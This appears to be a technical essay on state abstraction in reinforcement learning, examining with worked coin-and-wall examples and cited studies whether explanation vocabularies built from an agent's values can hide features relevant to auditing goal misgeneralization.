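The simplest way to turn a value function into a vocabulary would be to merge all states with the same V. This is not one of the five conditions, and it can fail badly because it can merge states that need different actions. If a coin worth 10 is one step to the left in one state and one step to the right in another, both states are worth 10 but the agent has to move in opposite directions. An agent that sees only V must act the same way in both states, so it will walk away from the coin in one of them.

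Grouping states by V alone is coarser than grouping them by optimal action and value together, but neither coarser nor finer than grouping them by optimal action alone. V alone merges a coin on the left with one equally far to the right, even though the optimal actions differ, and separates a coin one step to the right from one ten steps to the right, even though the optimal action is the same.

Hutter's theorems about V always add a requirement that merged states share an action. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar distinction between value-based methods, which are designed to keep the error in the value function small, and its own method, which is designed so that the best policy in the grouped task remains the best in the original. A vocabulary built on V alone could have a word for "one step from a reward" but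 none for which way the reward lies. That is a serious loss for an auditor, because the direction an agent takes is often good evidence of what it is pursuing.

### Where the explanation methods fall

The five conditions refer either to the best policy or to every policy, but a method that explains a trained agent usually has only that agent's policy and value estimates that may be wrong. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) defines a condition closer to this situation, under which merged states need the same Q only for one given policy. It also notes that methods for building such groupings "remain unclear".

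| Method | Closest condition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| APG Gen | optimal action and value | uses the agent's own action and value, and tolerates some difference in value |
| Decision-Relevant Selection | optimal Q | uses estimated Q, and tolerates some difference |
| Attribution in CoinRun | V alone | divides the critic's output among patterns instead of sorting states |

A theorem by Hutter covers groupings like APG Gen's. If the policy takes the same action in every state of a group, and the states' values under the policy differ by at most ε, then the values computed from the groups are within ε/(1 − γ) of the policy's real values. For actions the policy doesn't take, the groups give only an average Q over the merged states. An accurate graph of this kind could therefore support a claim about how well the agent will do, but not about how much value it would lose by taking a different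 action in a particular state.

But APG Gen doesn't guarantee a small ε. In the earlier example where the value depended on having exactly one of two features, APG Gen's single group has an ε of 10.

Critical-state summaries don't group states, but they depend on information that only some groupings preserve. Grouping states by optimal Q preserves the gap between the best and worst Q, which *HIGHLIGHTS* uses, but grouping them by optimal action and value can merge states with very different gaps. In the grid world of Walsh and colleagues, ColorUp carries a larger penalty as Color rises, so once it is the worst action available, the gap grows with Color too. A summary could then pick out states with high Color, while a graph that preserved only the best action and its value would not represent Color.

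### When values are only nearly equal

Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022) note in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* that in most real problems few or no states are identical in the required sense, so grouping only identical states saves little. Practical methods instead merge states that are similar enough, which requires theory to quantify the error this introduces.

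Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, answer this for optimal Q. If the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, then the policy that planning finds with the groups falls short of the best policy, from any starting state, by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

Their proof has three steps. First, because the smaller task averages over merged states, its Q-values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the real ones. Second, the action that looks best may be up to 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the real best action, because one estimate could be too high and the other too low. Third, the agent could make a mistake of that size at every step, and since 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯ = 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Hutter had already proved the same bound in a different way, in a setting where the agent's whole history takes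 the place of the state.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. For γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, but ε has to be below 0.005.

In the ring of four squares, the bound is far above the actual loss. With γ = 0.9, a vocabulary that records only whether the number is divisible by three merges states whose Q-values differ by up to 1.9. The bound on the loss is then 380, although no state is worth more than 10. The best policy for that grouping loses at most 0.9 from any square. A vocabulary with a large ε may therefore still be good, although the bound can prove this only when ε is very small.

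The guarantees for the other conditions are weaker. For states with nearly the same one-step model, Abel and colleagues' bound grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if rewards and transition probabilities match to within about 0.00000005. For states that share an optimal action and have nearly the same value, Hutter bounded the error in the estimated values but left open whether a similar bound holds for the resulting policy.

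Near-equality also makes the groups harder to name. Suppose three states have Q-values of 0, 0.004 and 0.008, and ε is 0.005. The second can merge with either of the others, but the first and third are too far apart to share a group, so somebody has to decide where the second belongs. Abel's thesis includes a version that avoids this by cutting the Q scale into fixed intervals and merging states that fall in the same interval for every action. It has a bound of the same form, with the interval width in place of ε. However, two states with almost identical Q-values can fall on opposite sides of a cut and get different names.

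All of these bounds assume that the Q-values used for grouping are correct. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proves that the total error in an estimated value function is at most the sum of the learning error and the abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. The learning error is the largest gap in any group between the estimate and the value implied by the rewards and the estimates for the states that follow. A critic that has only seen coins beside walls could have no gap on its training levels and a large one elsewhere. Someone would have to check the estimate on unfamiliar levels, using the intended reward, before the bound could be very informative about such an agent.

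Every guarantee here applies only to the reward used to compute the values. Even the one-step model condition compares rewards, so states that match under one reward may differ under another. In the simplified CoinRun example, the learned values are exactly right for an agent that earns its reward of 10 at the wall. They merge the two states in which the wall is one step away, regardless of where the coin is. For the wall reward, ε is 0, so the bound allows no loss. For the coin reward, the values of the same two states differ by 6.1, so ε is at least that large.

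## When does such a vocabulary hide a feature that matters?

A vocabulary can leave out the one feature an agent's designers care about. In an invented example, each state has two features. C is 1 if a coin is within reach and 0 if not, and W is defined the same way for a wall. The designers reward only coins, so the true value is 10 × C. The agent has learned to value walls instead, so its learned value is 10 × W.

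| Coin (C) | Wall (W) | True value | Learned value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the agent takes the same action in all four states, so APG Gen, which first sorts states by action, puts them in one group. In what follows, the agent stays the same, but the vocabulary changes because the sample of recorded states changes.

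### Three samples from one agent

| Sample | Importance of wall | Importance of coin | Resulting vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin and wall always together, present half the time | 5 | 5 | "coin" or "wall", depending on how the program breaks ties |
| Even: all four combinations equally common | 5 | 0 | "wall" |
| Mixed: 2% of states from the even sample, the rest from training | 5 | 4.9 | "wall" |

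In the training sample, states with a wall have an average learned value of 10 and states without one average 0. Half the states have a wall, so the wall feature's importance is 10 × ½ = 5. The coin is present in exactly the same states, so its importance is also 5. Topin and Veloso's pseudocode for APG Gen has no rule for breaking ties, so a typical program would take whichever feature comes first in the list.

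If that feature is the coin, the algorithm splits the states into those with a coin and those without. Every state in the first group also has a wall and no state in the second group does, so the wall's importance is 0 within each group and the algorithm stops. The finished vocabulary has one word, "coin", with a learned value of 10 when a coin is present and 0 when it isn't. This wrongly suggests that the agent has the goal its designers wanted.

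This example also contradicts two of Topin and Veloso's claims, that the agent is oblivious to features outside a group's description and that a feature's importance measures the expected change in value when it flips. The wall is outside the description and has an importance of 0, but removing it while leaving the coin in place lowers the learned value by 10. Both claims fail because removing only the wall produces a state that isn't in the sample.

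An agent that really valued coins, with a learned value of 10 × C, would have the same learned value as this one in every state of the training sample. No method that uses only those states and their values can therefore distinguish the two agents.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about models trained on the same data with different random seeds. When two features are strongly correlated and equally useful, some models rely mostly on one and some mostly on the other. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair in order at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging each feature's importance over 25 or more models, which ranks such features as tied.

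The measure in APG Gen detects that tie for a single model, but the algorithm discards it because it must choose one feature to split on. Reporting the tie would be more honest, since the reader would at least see "wall". But neither reporting the tie nor averaging over many agents would show which of the two features this particular agent values.

In the even sample, the wall still has an importance of 5, but the coin's importance is 0, because states with and without a coin both have an average learned value of 5. The algorithm splits on the wall and stops. The vocabulary therefore contains the spurious concept (the wall) and omits the feature the agent ignores (the coin), and the true value within each group still ranges from 0 to 10.

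For an auditor this is much better than the training sample, because anyone who knows that walls give no reward has a reason to worry. But the warning comes entirely from the spurious concept, and some faulty agents don't have one. Suppose an agent values coins correctly but ignores a hazard H that lowers the value by 10. The learned value is then 10 × C, and the true value is 10 × C − 10 × H. If all four combinations of coin and hazard are equally common, the coin has an importance of 5 and the hazard has 0. The vocabulary is again "coin", and this time the agent does value coins. But the true value of a state with a coin is 10 without the hazard and 0 with it.

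### When the coin and the wall rarely come apart

Many real recordings probably fall between these extremes. Let d be the fraction of states drawn from the even sample, with the rest drawn from training. With d = 0.02, only 1% of states have a coin without a wall or a wall without a coin, because half of the even sample's states have both or neither. Of the states with a coin, 99% also have a wall, so their average learned value is 9.9. Of the states without a coin, 1% have a wall, so their average is 0.1. The coin's importance is therefore (9.9 − 0.1) × ½ = 4.9. In general, the coin's importance is 5(1 − d), while the wall's stays at 5.

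The factor 1 − d is the correlation between the coin and the wall. It also explains the near-tie in the extreme case that Zien and colleagues describe. A feature the agent ignores can therefore score 98% as high as the feature it relies on.

A strong negative correlation can hide a feature just as a positive one can, because only the size of the correlation matters. Suppose an auditor moves the coin away from the wall in every level, then records only states with exactly one of them in reach. The correlation is −1, and the coin and the wall tie at 5 again. The vocabulary might still be "coin", although the graph would now show a learned value of 0 for states with the coin in reach and 10 for states without it, which should look strange.

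An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training includes some mismatches. In *Cheese in the Corner*, one of the tasks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a mouse must find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Agents given standard training pursued the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% or more of the training levels. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish. If 5% of the states in the coin-and-wall example were mismatched, d would be 0.1 and the coin would still have an importance of 4.5.

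The wall's lead of 5 over 4.9 is small, but chance can't reverse it in this example because the learned value depends only on the wall. The coin's importance in any sample is the wall's importance multiplied by the size of their correlation in that sample, so the coin can tie with the wall but never beat it. They tie when the sample contains no mismatched states. With 100 independent states, the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%.

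However, recorded states are rarely independent. In a platform game, the coin usually stays in the same place for a whole level, so 10,000 steps from 100 levels may provide only about 100 independent chances to see a mismatch.

A real critic's estimates are also less regular than this one's. Matched states contribute equally to the importance of both features, so the ranking depends on the mismatched ones. If the two kinds of mismatch are equally common, the wall ranks higher when the agent gives a higher average value to a wall without a coin than to a coin without a wall. The wall's lead is d/2 times the difference between those averages, or 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 here. The critic has also had the least training on mismatched states. If a large, balanced sample contains only one of them, a coin without a wall, an estimate above 5 instead of the correct 0 is enough to rank the coin first.

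The threshold ε can then make the mistake permanent. Suppose the algorithm splits the mixed sample on the coin. In the half with coins, only 1% of states lack a wall, so the wall's importance is about 0.995, as in the earlier example of a rare feature. With ε = 1, the algorithm stops with "coin" again as the whole vocabulary, even though the sample contains evidence that the agent follows walls. With ε = 0.9, it would split once more and name the wall.

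The abstraction error that Raman and colleagues use is less affected by how rare mismatches are, because it depends on the worst case. If the Q-values differ in the same way as the learned values here, "coin" alone has an error of 10 as soon as the sample includes one coin without a wall and one with a wall. "Wall" alone has an error of 0. Minimizing this error would therefore select "wall", the right word for describing the agent, even if mismatches were extremely rare. But adding "coin" would not reduce the error, because it is already 0.

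### Two questions about a correlated feature

Correlated features are a long-standing difficulty in work on explaining predictions. Much of the research on this difficulty concerns Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. The method reveals the features one at a time in every possible order, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages the changes for each feature. It needs a rule for calculating the expected output while some features are unknown, and two rules are common.

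*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes conditional and interventional values as measures of different things. A conditional value measures how the expected output changes when someone observes a feature. An interventional value measures how the expected output changes when someone sets the feature and leaves the others alone. The two agree only when the features are independent.

The training sample shows how much they can differ. For a state with both a coin and a wall, the expected learned value is 5 before anything is known about the state.

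| Method | Reveal coin, then wall | Reveal wall, then coin | Coin's share | Wall's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 5 → 10 → 10 | 5 → 10 → 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Interventional | 5 → 5 → 10 | 5 → 10 → 10 | 0 | 5 |

Under the conditional rule, learning that there is a coin raises the expected value to 10, because in this sample a coin always appears with a wall. Under the interventional rule, adding a coin doesn't change the probability of a wall, so the expected value stays at 5. Only the interventional rule reveals that the agent values walls. To apply it, the program had to run the critic on a coin without a wall, which never occurred in training.

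*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a disagreement about whether to use the interventional or the conditional value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional value in almost all cases, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional value for risk management, because the interventional one tests models on inputs that never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) suggests that the right choice depends on the purpose. People who want to know why a model made a prediction about them need an explanation that is true to the model. Scientists looking for real relationships may prefer one that is true to the data, but such an explanation can credit a feature the model doesn't use.

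An auditor looking for a wrong goal needs the first kind, and unfamiliar inputs are a weaker objection here because the agent may well meet them after deployment. But erasing a wall from an image can produce something unlike any real level, and the critic's response to it may be arbitrary. Someone also has to know that the wall is worth erasing.

The importance measure in APG Gen is conditional, as is the main approach in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025). To explain an agent's actions, the latter approach fills in unknown features using the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. This makes sense for describing ordinary behaviour, but the evidence about an agent then depends on which states it usually visits. Raman and colleagues also sample states from the policy's own play. An agent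 that always heads straight for the wall may rarely go near a coin elsewhere, so even recordings from altered levels may contain few of the states an auditor wants.

### How much the true value can vary within a group

A simple bound shows what an explanation built from learned values can guarantee. Write V for the true value and L for the learned value. Suppose L varies by at most ε within a group and is within δ of V in every state. (Here ε is the actual spread of learned values in the group, which APG Gen's threshold doesn't control.) Then for any two states s and t in the group:

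|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ |V(s) − L(s)| + |L(s) − L(t)| + |L(t) − V(t)| ≤ δ + ε + δ

The first inequality holds because going from V(s) to V(t) through L(s) and L(t) can't be shorter than going directly. The true value therefore varies by at most ε + 2δ within a group. Splitting the groups further can reduce ε but not δ.

No bound smaller than ε + 2δ would hold in general. If an agent's learned value is 5 everywhere and the true value is 10 × C, then ε is 0 and δ is 5, so the bound is 10, and the true value does vary by 10. Since all true values in the example lie between 0 and 10, the bound rules nothing out once it reaches 10. In the even sample, ε is 0 and δ is 10, so the bound is 20.

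The same reasoning gives a test for spurious concepts. If the learned values of two states differ by more than 2δ, their true values must differ too. A concept that changes the learned value by more than 2δ, with everything else held fixed, is therefore not spurious. The wall changes the learned value by 10, but 2δ is 20, so the wall doesn't pass this test.

Raman and colleagues prove a similar theorem about choosing concepts with inaccurate Q-values. They assume that every estimated Q-value is within δ of the policy's real one. The Q-distance between two states can then be wrong by up to 2δ, as can the abstraction error of any list of concepts. The rest of the proof has three steps:

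1. The real error of the chosen list is at most its estimated error plus 2δ. This is the bound above, with Q in place of V.
2. The estimated error of the chosen list is no larger than that of the truly best list, because the method picks the list with the lowest estimate.
3. The estimated error of the best list is at most its real error plus 2δ.

The chosen list is therefore at most 4δ worse than the best one. If the best list has an abstraction error of ε, the theorem limits the resulting loss of value to 2(ε + 4δ)/(1 − γ)². Like the bound from Abel and colleagues on which it builds, this bound is informative only for very small errors. If no state is worth more than 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only when ε + 4δ is below 0.05. Even with ε = 0, δ would have to be below 0.0125, and in the coin-and-wall example δ is 10.

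The δ in this theorem is the error in estimating how much of a given reward the policy will collect. It does not measure the gap between two goals. Like the earlier guarantees, the theorem could therefore hold with δ = 0 for a reward function that rewards walls.

Both results also require a δ that holds in every state, which the training sample can't provide. In the example, the error is 0 in each state seen in training and 10 in each of the other two. Someone who checked only the training states would find that, among those states, the true value is constant within each group. Recording more of them wouldn't change that finding or guarantee that it holds for a coin without a wall.

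The mixed sample contains some of the missing states, but the average error could still hide the problem. With d = 0.02, the learned value is wrong by 10 in 1% of states, so the average error is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the critic would look excellent.

### Is a missing concept a clue?

A missing word can be evidence of a problem, but only if the auditor has already thought of the feature it names. If an auditor knows that the agent is supposed to collect coins, and the vocabulary for the even sample contains only "wall", then the absence of "coin" suggests that something is wrong. This is a good reason to write down the expected concepts before looking at the explanation. An auditor who hasn't thought of a feature is unlikely to notice its absence, because the vocabulary also lacks thousands of other words, most of which ought to be missing, and nothing in it distinguishes these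 from a word that should be there.

Whether the vocabulary hides a feature also depends on the sample. If "coin" ties with another feature in the training sample, it can appear in the vocabulary of an agent that ignores coins, which would falsely reassure an auditor who checks for it. It can also be missing from the vocabulary of an agent that values coins correctly, if the other feature is chosen instead.

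An experiment with image classifiers gives some idea of how much it helps to suspect a feature in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag added to X-rays of children's hands, and tested whether several kinds of explanation revealed this. One kind scores how much a model's output depends on each concept on a list supplied by the user. When the list included the tag, the scores showed that the model relied on it. When the list contained only ordinary medical concepts, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the faulty model's scores from a normal model's, so the scores gave no sign that a concept was missing.

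Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Without any explanation, the median rating of the faulty models was 4. Among people who hadn't been warned, each of the three types of explanation lowered it to 3, the middle of the scale. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores led to a median of 2. So the explanations made people more cautious, but no group without a warning clearly rejected the faulty models.

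The planted signals in these experiments correspond to the wall, a distinction that the model uses but shouldn't. A feature that the model ignores should be harder to find, because the model's output doesn't respond to it and an explanation has nothing to highlight. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test ignored features.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. Such research compares explanations of models with and without the fault, but an auditor usually has only one agent and no fault-free copy. Even with a fault-free copy, the comparison would fail on the training sample, because agents that value coins and agents that value walls produce the same numbers there.

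### Ignoring a feature and caring about it a little

So far the agent has been indifferent to coins. Suppose instead that its learned value is 10 × W + 2 × C, so that a coin adds a fifth of what it should. In the even sample, the wall has an importance of 5 and the coin 2 × ½ = 1. With ε = 1, the algorithm splits on the wall and stops, because the coin's importance doesn't exceed the threshold. The vocabulary is "wall", as it was for the indifferent agent.

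If the two agents act on these values, they will behave differently when the choice is between a coin and nothing. The indifferent agent has no preference, while the other takes the coin. Both agents go for the wall when the choice is between a coin and a wall. An auditor who tested the second agent only in places without walls would see it reliably collect coins, and might conclude that it had learned the right goal.

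A lower threshold would distinguish the two agents. With ε = 0.5, the coin appears in the second agent's vocabulary, while no positive threshold makes it appear in the first's. In a real network, though, almost every feature will slightly affect the estimate or be slightly correlated with something that does. A threshold low enough to catch every weak preference would also admit many irrelevant words, and the vocabulary would no longer be short.

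A feature can have an importance of exactly zero and still affect the learned value. This can happen in the earlier pattern, where the value depends on having exactly one of two features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that it can also happen with a suppressor, a feature that reveals nothing about the answer by itself but helps a model correct for noise in another feature. Suppose a critic calculates the distance to a wall by subtracting the camera's shift from the wall's position on the screen. If the shift is unrelated to the actual distance, the average learned value is the same for every shift, so the shift's importance is zero. But changing only the recorded shift would change the estimate.

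Even if the critic's value estimates don't depend on coins, the actor's behaviour may. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that dividing a value function among features explains the function as a predictor, but not the agent's behaviour or performance.

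## Would a finer abstraction keep the missing features?

If a vocabulary leaves out the coin because it merges too many states, merging fewer can restore the coin, but only if something in the agent's output changes with it. For example, grouping states by Q instead of value alone separates states with the coin on the left from states with the coin equally far to the right.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to coins, so that moving or removing one never changes its learned value, its learned Q for any action, or the action it takes. Any rule that groups states by these outputs must therefore merge states that differ only in the coin. This holds even if the rule uses Q instead of V, or merges only states whose outputs match exactly. The missing distinction has to come from outside the agent, either from another reward or from how the environment behaves.

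### Can the environment supply the distinction?

Preserving the one-step model, the finest of the five conditions, uses the environment's transitions, but transitions alone don't pick out any feature. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2018) defines the condition to compare rewards as well as transitions. If every reward is 0, a single group containing all the states satisfies it, because every action leads to that group with probability 1. The condition can separate states only if rewards differ between some of them or somebody has labeled certain states.

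In CoinRun, reaching the coin ends a training episode, so the coin matters even when the reward depends only on walls. Suppose a wall worth 10 is ten steps away and a coin lies in the path, one step ahead. Going straight ahead then earns 0 instead of the 3.9 it would earn without the coin. A grouping that preserves the one-step model for the wall reward would therefore keep the coin, but as an obstacle. The grouping would also distinguish the coin without any reward if "episode over" were a separate group from the start.

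The trained critic could not have learned this, because the coin was always next to the wall in training. An auditor would have to run the environment with coins in new places and build the grouping from the results. Even then, the grouping for the wall reward would separate states with and without a coin only because coins happen to end the episode. If a coin vanished when touched instead, it would not affect whether or when the agent reached the wall, and the grouping would merge those states.

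### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

The training reward is another outside source, but it helps only if the designers got it right. The agent in the earlier example values coins correctly but ignores a hazard that should lower the value by 10. The training reward may have included a penalty for the hazard that the agent failed to learn, which would be goal misgeneralization if the agent stayed competent. Or the designers may have forgotten the penalty, in which case the agent learned the reward accurately.

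| What went wrong | Training reward covers | Agent values | Vocabulary from the agent's values | Vocabulary from the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | coins and hazards | coins | "coin" | "coin", "hazard" |
| The reward | coins only | coins | "coin" | "coin" |

The agent's own vocabulary is the same whether the agent learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong reward. Comparing it with a vocabulary built from the training reward exposes the wrong goal but not the wrong reward. With the wrong reward, even a grouping that preserves the one-step model merges states that differ only in the hazard, unless the hazard also affects how the agent reaches coins. The grouping would probably keep a pit for that reason, but it would drop a fragile object that the agent can walk through without slowing down.

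Even when the reward is correct, the auditor needs the reward function, not just the rewards recorded in training. If coins and walls always appeared together, the records fit a reward for walls as well as they fit a reward for coins. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) notes a similar limit on its own method, which learns groupings from recorded transitions. If the recordings don't cover every state and action, the grouping may predict only some rewards accurately. Designers who wrote the reward as code can run it on a coin without a wall. If the reward came from human ratings, somebody would have to rate the new situations.

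### Reusing a grouping after the reward changes

Research on transfer, where an agent reuses in one task what it learned in another, gives some evidence about how many of the distinctions needed for one reward are kept in a grouping built for a different reward. These experiments measured how well agents learn or act, not how well people understand them. Still, if a grouping lacks one of these distinctions, a vocabulary based on that grouping has no word for it.

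Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, describe an agent on a three-by-three grid that earns a reward for reaching the right-hand column. Moving right is always best, so a grouping by best action can put all nine squares together. If the reward moves to the middle column, this grouping is useless, because the agent has to move right from one side and left from the other. A grouping that keeps the three columns separate still works. But it drops the rows, so it wouldn't help with tasks arranged in rows, as Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020) point out in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*.

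The three-column grouping is reward-predictive, meaning that the group alone is enough to predict the average reward at each step of any sequence of actions, including sequences a sensible agent would never choose. A grouping by value only has to predict total reward under one policy, so it can hide many differences between states. In one of Lehnert and Littman's examples, taking action b once and then action a repeatedly earns 0, 0.5, 0.5, … from one state and 0, 1, 1, … from another. A policy that acts at random has the same Q-values in both states, so grouping by those values merges them, even though the best first action differs.

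The same paper tests both kinds of grouping by sorting the 100 squares of a grid into 50 groups. Since value falls with distance from the goal, grouping by optimal Q merged squares in different corners. In a second task, with different barriers and rewards, those corners needed different actions, and an agent that reused the grouping failed to finish within 5,000 steps, while a near-optimal agent needed at most 22. The reward-predictive grouping mostly merged neighbouring squares, so it roughly preserved the agent's location. Agents that reused a learned version of it often found a near-optimal policy with less data than an agent that learned without grouping.

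The most informative experiment for this question uses a combination lock. The lock has three dials with the digits 0 to 4, which gives 125 states. Each of three actions turns one dial by one digit. In training, the right-hand dial is broken and spins at random after every step. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both show 4. The right-hand dial has no effect on reward, so a reward-predictive grouping can ignore it and needs only 25 groups.

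Lehnert and Littman then changed the lock in two ways. Both test locks reverse the direction of the left dial. Test Lock 1 opens at left 2 and middle 3, and the right-hand dial is still broken. Test Lock 2 opens at left 2 and right 3, and the middle dial is the broken one. The results, averaged over 20 runs, were:

| Grouping reused from training | Test Lock 1 | Test Lock 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By optimal Q | slower than no grouping | slower than no grouping |
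| Reward-predictive | almost as fast as a hand-written grouping that ignores the broken dial | worse than no grouping |

Grouping states by optimal Q-values can merge states that require different actions on another lock. Suppose the left and middle dials show 2 and 1 in one state, and 0 and 3 in another. On the training lock, both states are five turns from opening. Turning either working dial leaves four turns, and using the third action leaves five, so the Q-values match for every action and the states merge. On Test Lock 1, the first state already has the correct left digit, so the agent has to turn the middle dial. In the second, the middle digit is correct, so the agent has to turn the left dial. The vocabulary describes both states as "five turns from opening" and has no term for the digits that distinguish them.

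The reward-predictive grouping keeps the digits on both working dials, so it still works when the combination changes. On Test Lock 2, it keeps a dial that no longer matters and drops one that now does. No finer condition would have solved this recurring problem of the ignored feature. On the training lock, even a grouping that preserves the one-step model can drop the right-hand dial, because that dial's position affects neither the reward nor the movement of the other dials. The test changed both the reward and how the dials move, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a new reward.

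Lehnert and colleagues checked whether the advantage of reward-predictive groupings depends on a particular learning algorithm. They listed all 21,147 ways of sorting nine states into groups. On one task, they scored each grouping by how much reward it let an agent earn and, separately, by how accurately it predicted rewards along random sequences of actions. They then tested the top 5% by each score on other tasks. In all three families of tasks, the groupings chosen for prediction earned more on average than those chosen for reward. In the family where walls and rewards moved around a grid, the advantage shrank when they allowed only three groups, because an agent navigating a grid needs to know its position.

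In another experiment, an agent faced sequences of 20 tasks built from two hidden groupings and could keep groupings to reuse. It needed only two for optimal reward when it chose them by how well they predicted rewards, but between four and five at best when it chose them by the reward they allowed. The agent had complete tables of every task's transitions and rewards, which an auditor of a large system won't have.

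Most of these tasks shared a hidden structure by design, so the results are encouraging mainly for goals that depend on the same features. A grouping that keeps the character's position in CoinRun would suit a reward for reaching any fixed place. But the position of a coin that moves from level to level is a separate feature, and a reward for reaching walls may give no reason to keep it.

### Keeping whatever any reward needs

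Another approach is to build groupings for several rewards and combine them. Walsh and colleagues do this for tasks. They solve a set of source tasks, group the states of each, and list the features each grouping uses. They keep a feature for future tasks if at least one source task needed it. They call this union rule "safe", but their guarantees require many source tasks, and they warn that the rule may leave out necessary features if there are few source tasks or the new task is a rare kind.

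If a feature matters in one task out of 50 and the source tasks are drawn independently, a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of missing it. With 150 tasks, the chance is about 5%. A larger sample doesn't help if the feature matters in none of the tasks that the sampling can produce.

The rule extends to a list of candidate rewards in one environment. In the coin-and-wall example, a reward for coins needs the coin and a reward for walls needs the wall, so the union keeps both and separates all four states. A mistaken candidate can lengthen the vocabulary but can't remove anything from it, which helps an auditor who isn't sure what the agent is pursuing. But the hazard will still be missing unless someone includes a reward that depends on it.

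Including every possible reward would solve that problem but leave no abstraction. For any two states, some reward is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so the union over all rewards keeps every state separate. Lehnert and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A grouping that merges no states preserves whatever later tasks might need, but they call it "not really 'abstract'" because it doesn't show which states are alike.

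Vereecken and colleagues offer a compromise. They describe each step by its outcomes, such as stepping on a green or red tile, and calculate the reward by giving each outcome a weight. In one example, green tiles have a weight of 10 in two tasks, while red tiles have a weight of -10 in the first task and -1 in the second. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes in both. This test doesn't use the weights, so an outcome can have a weight of 0 and remain in the vocabulary. If "touched a coin" is one of the outcomes, the grouping preserves information about which coins the agent can reach, even if the agent gives them no weight.

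This is the right kind of abstraction for an agent with a wrong goal, because the agent's preferences can no longer remove a feature. But someone still has to put coins on the list of outcomes. Vereecken and colleagues assume that the outcomes and predictions of them are available, and leave learning both to future work.

Their equivalence can also be too coarse when chance is involved. In one example, every fixed plan earns 1 on average from either of two states, but from one of them an agent can always earn 2 if it observes which state it has reached before choosing its second action. The guarantee that an optimal policy carries over therefore applies only to tasks where a fixed plan can do as well as choosing each action after seeing the current state, which includes every task without chance.

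### Successor features

Successor features also separate outcomes from their weights, but they describe what happens under one policy. For each state and first action, they record the expected discounted amount of each outcome if the agent then follows that policy. If ψ(s, a) is this list of amounts and w is the list of weights, then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The reward at each step is a weighted sum of outcomes, so the discounted total reward is the same weighted sum of the outcomes' discounted totals. An auditor can change the weights w to see how the agent's behaviour scores under another reward, without running the agent again.

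In an invented example, an agent always heads for a wall one step to its right, and the episode ends when it reaches the wall. Touching a coin doesn't end the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the two numbers in each cell are the discounted amounts of "coin" and "wall".

| Position of the coin | Step right first | Step left first |
|---|---|---|
| at the wall | 1, 1 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| one step left | 0, 1 | 1, 0.81 |
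| two steps left | 0, 1 | 0, 0.81 |
| no coin | 0, 1 | 0, 0.81 |

With a weight of 10 for walls and 0 for coins, stepping right is worth 10 and stepping left is worth 8.1 in every row. Grouping by learned Q therefore merges all four states. Grouping by successor features still separates the first two from the others, even though coins have a weight of 0.

But the last two rows are identical. After one step left, the agent turns back towards the wall and never reaches the more distant coin. Successor features count only the coins that the agent would collect if it took one freely chosen action and then followed its policy, so they can still miss most of the coins when the agent ignores coins. Adding successor features for a policy that seeks coins would distinguish these rows, and so would checking every sequence of actions. Lehnert and colleagues also note that successor features depend on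 the environment's transitions, so they have to be relearned when the transitions change.

### The price is a longer vocabulary

The number of features needed grows quickly as an abstraction keeps more distinctions. Vereecken and colleagues counted the groups in a family of grid worlds with six cells, four actions and a single outcome, reaching the goal. The family has 660 tasks and 2,544 states, which their equivalence reduces to 370 groups. But describing a state still takes 5,460 yes-or-no features, one for each sequence of up to six actions. Sequences of up to ten actions would require about 1.4 million.

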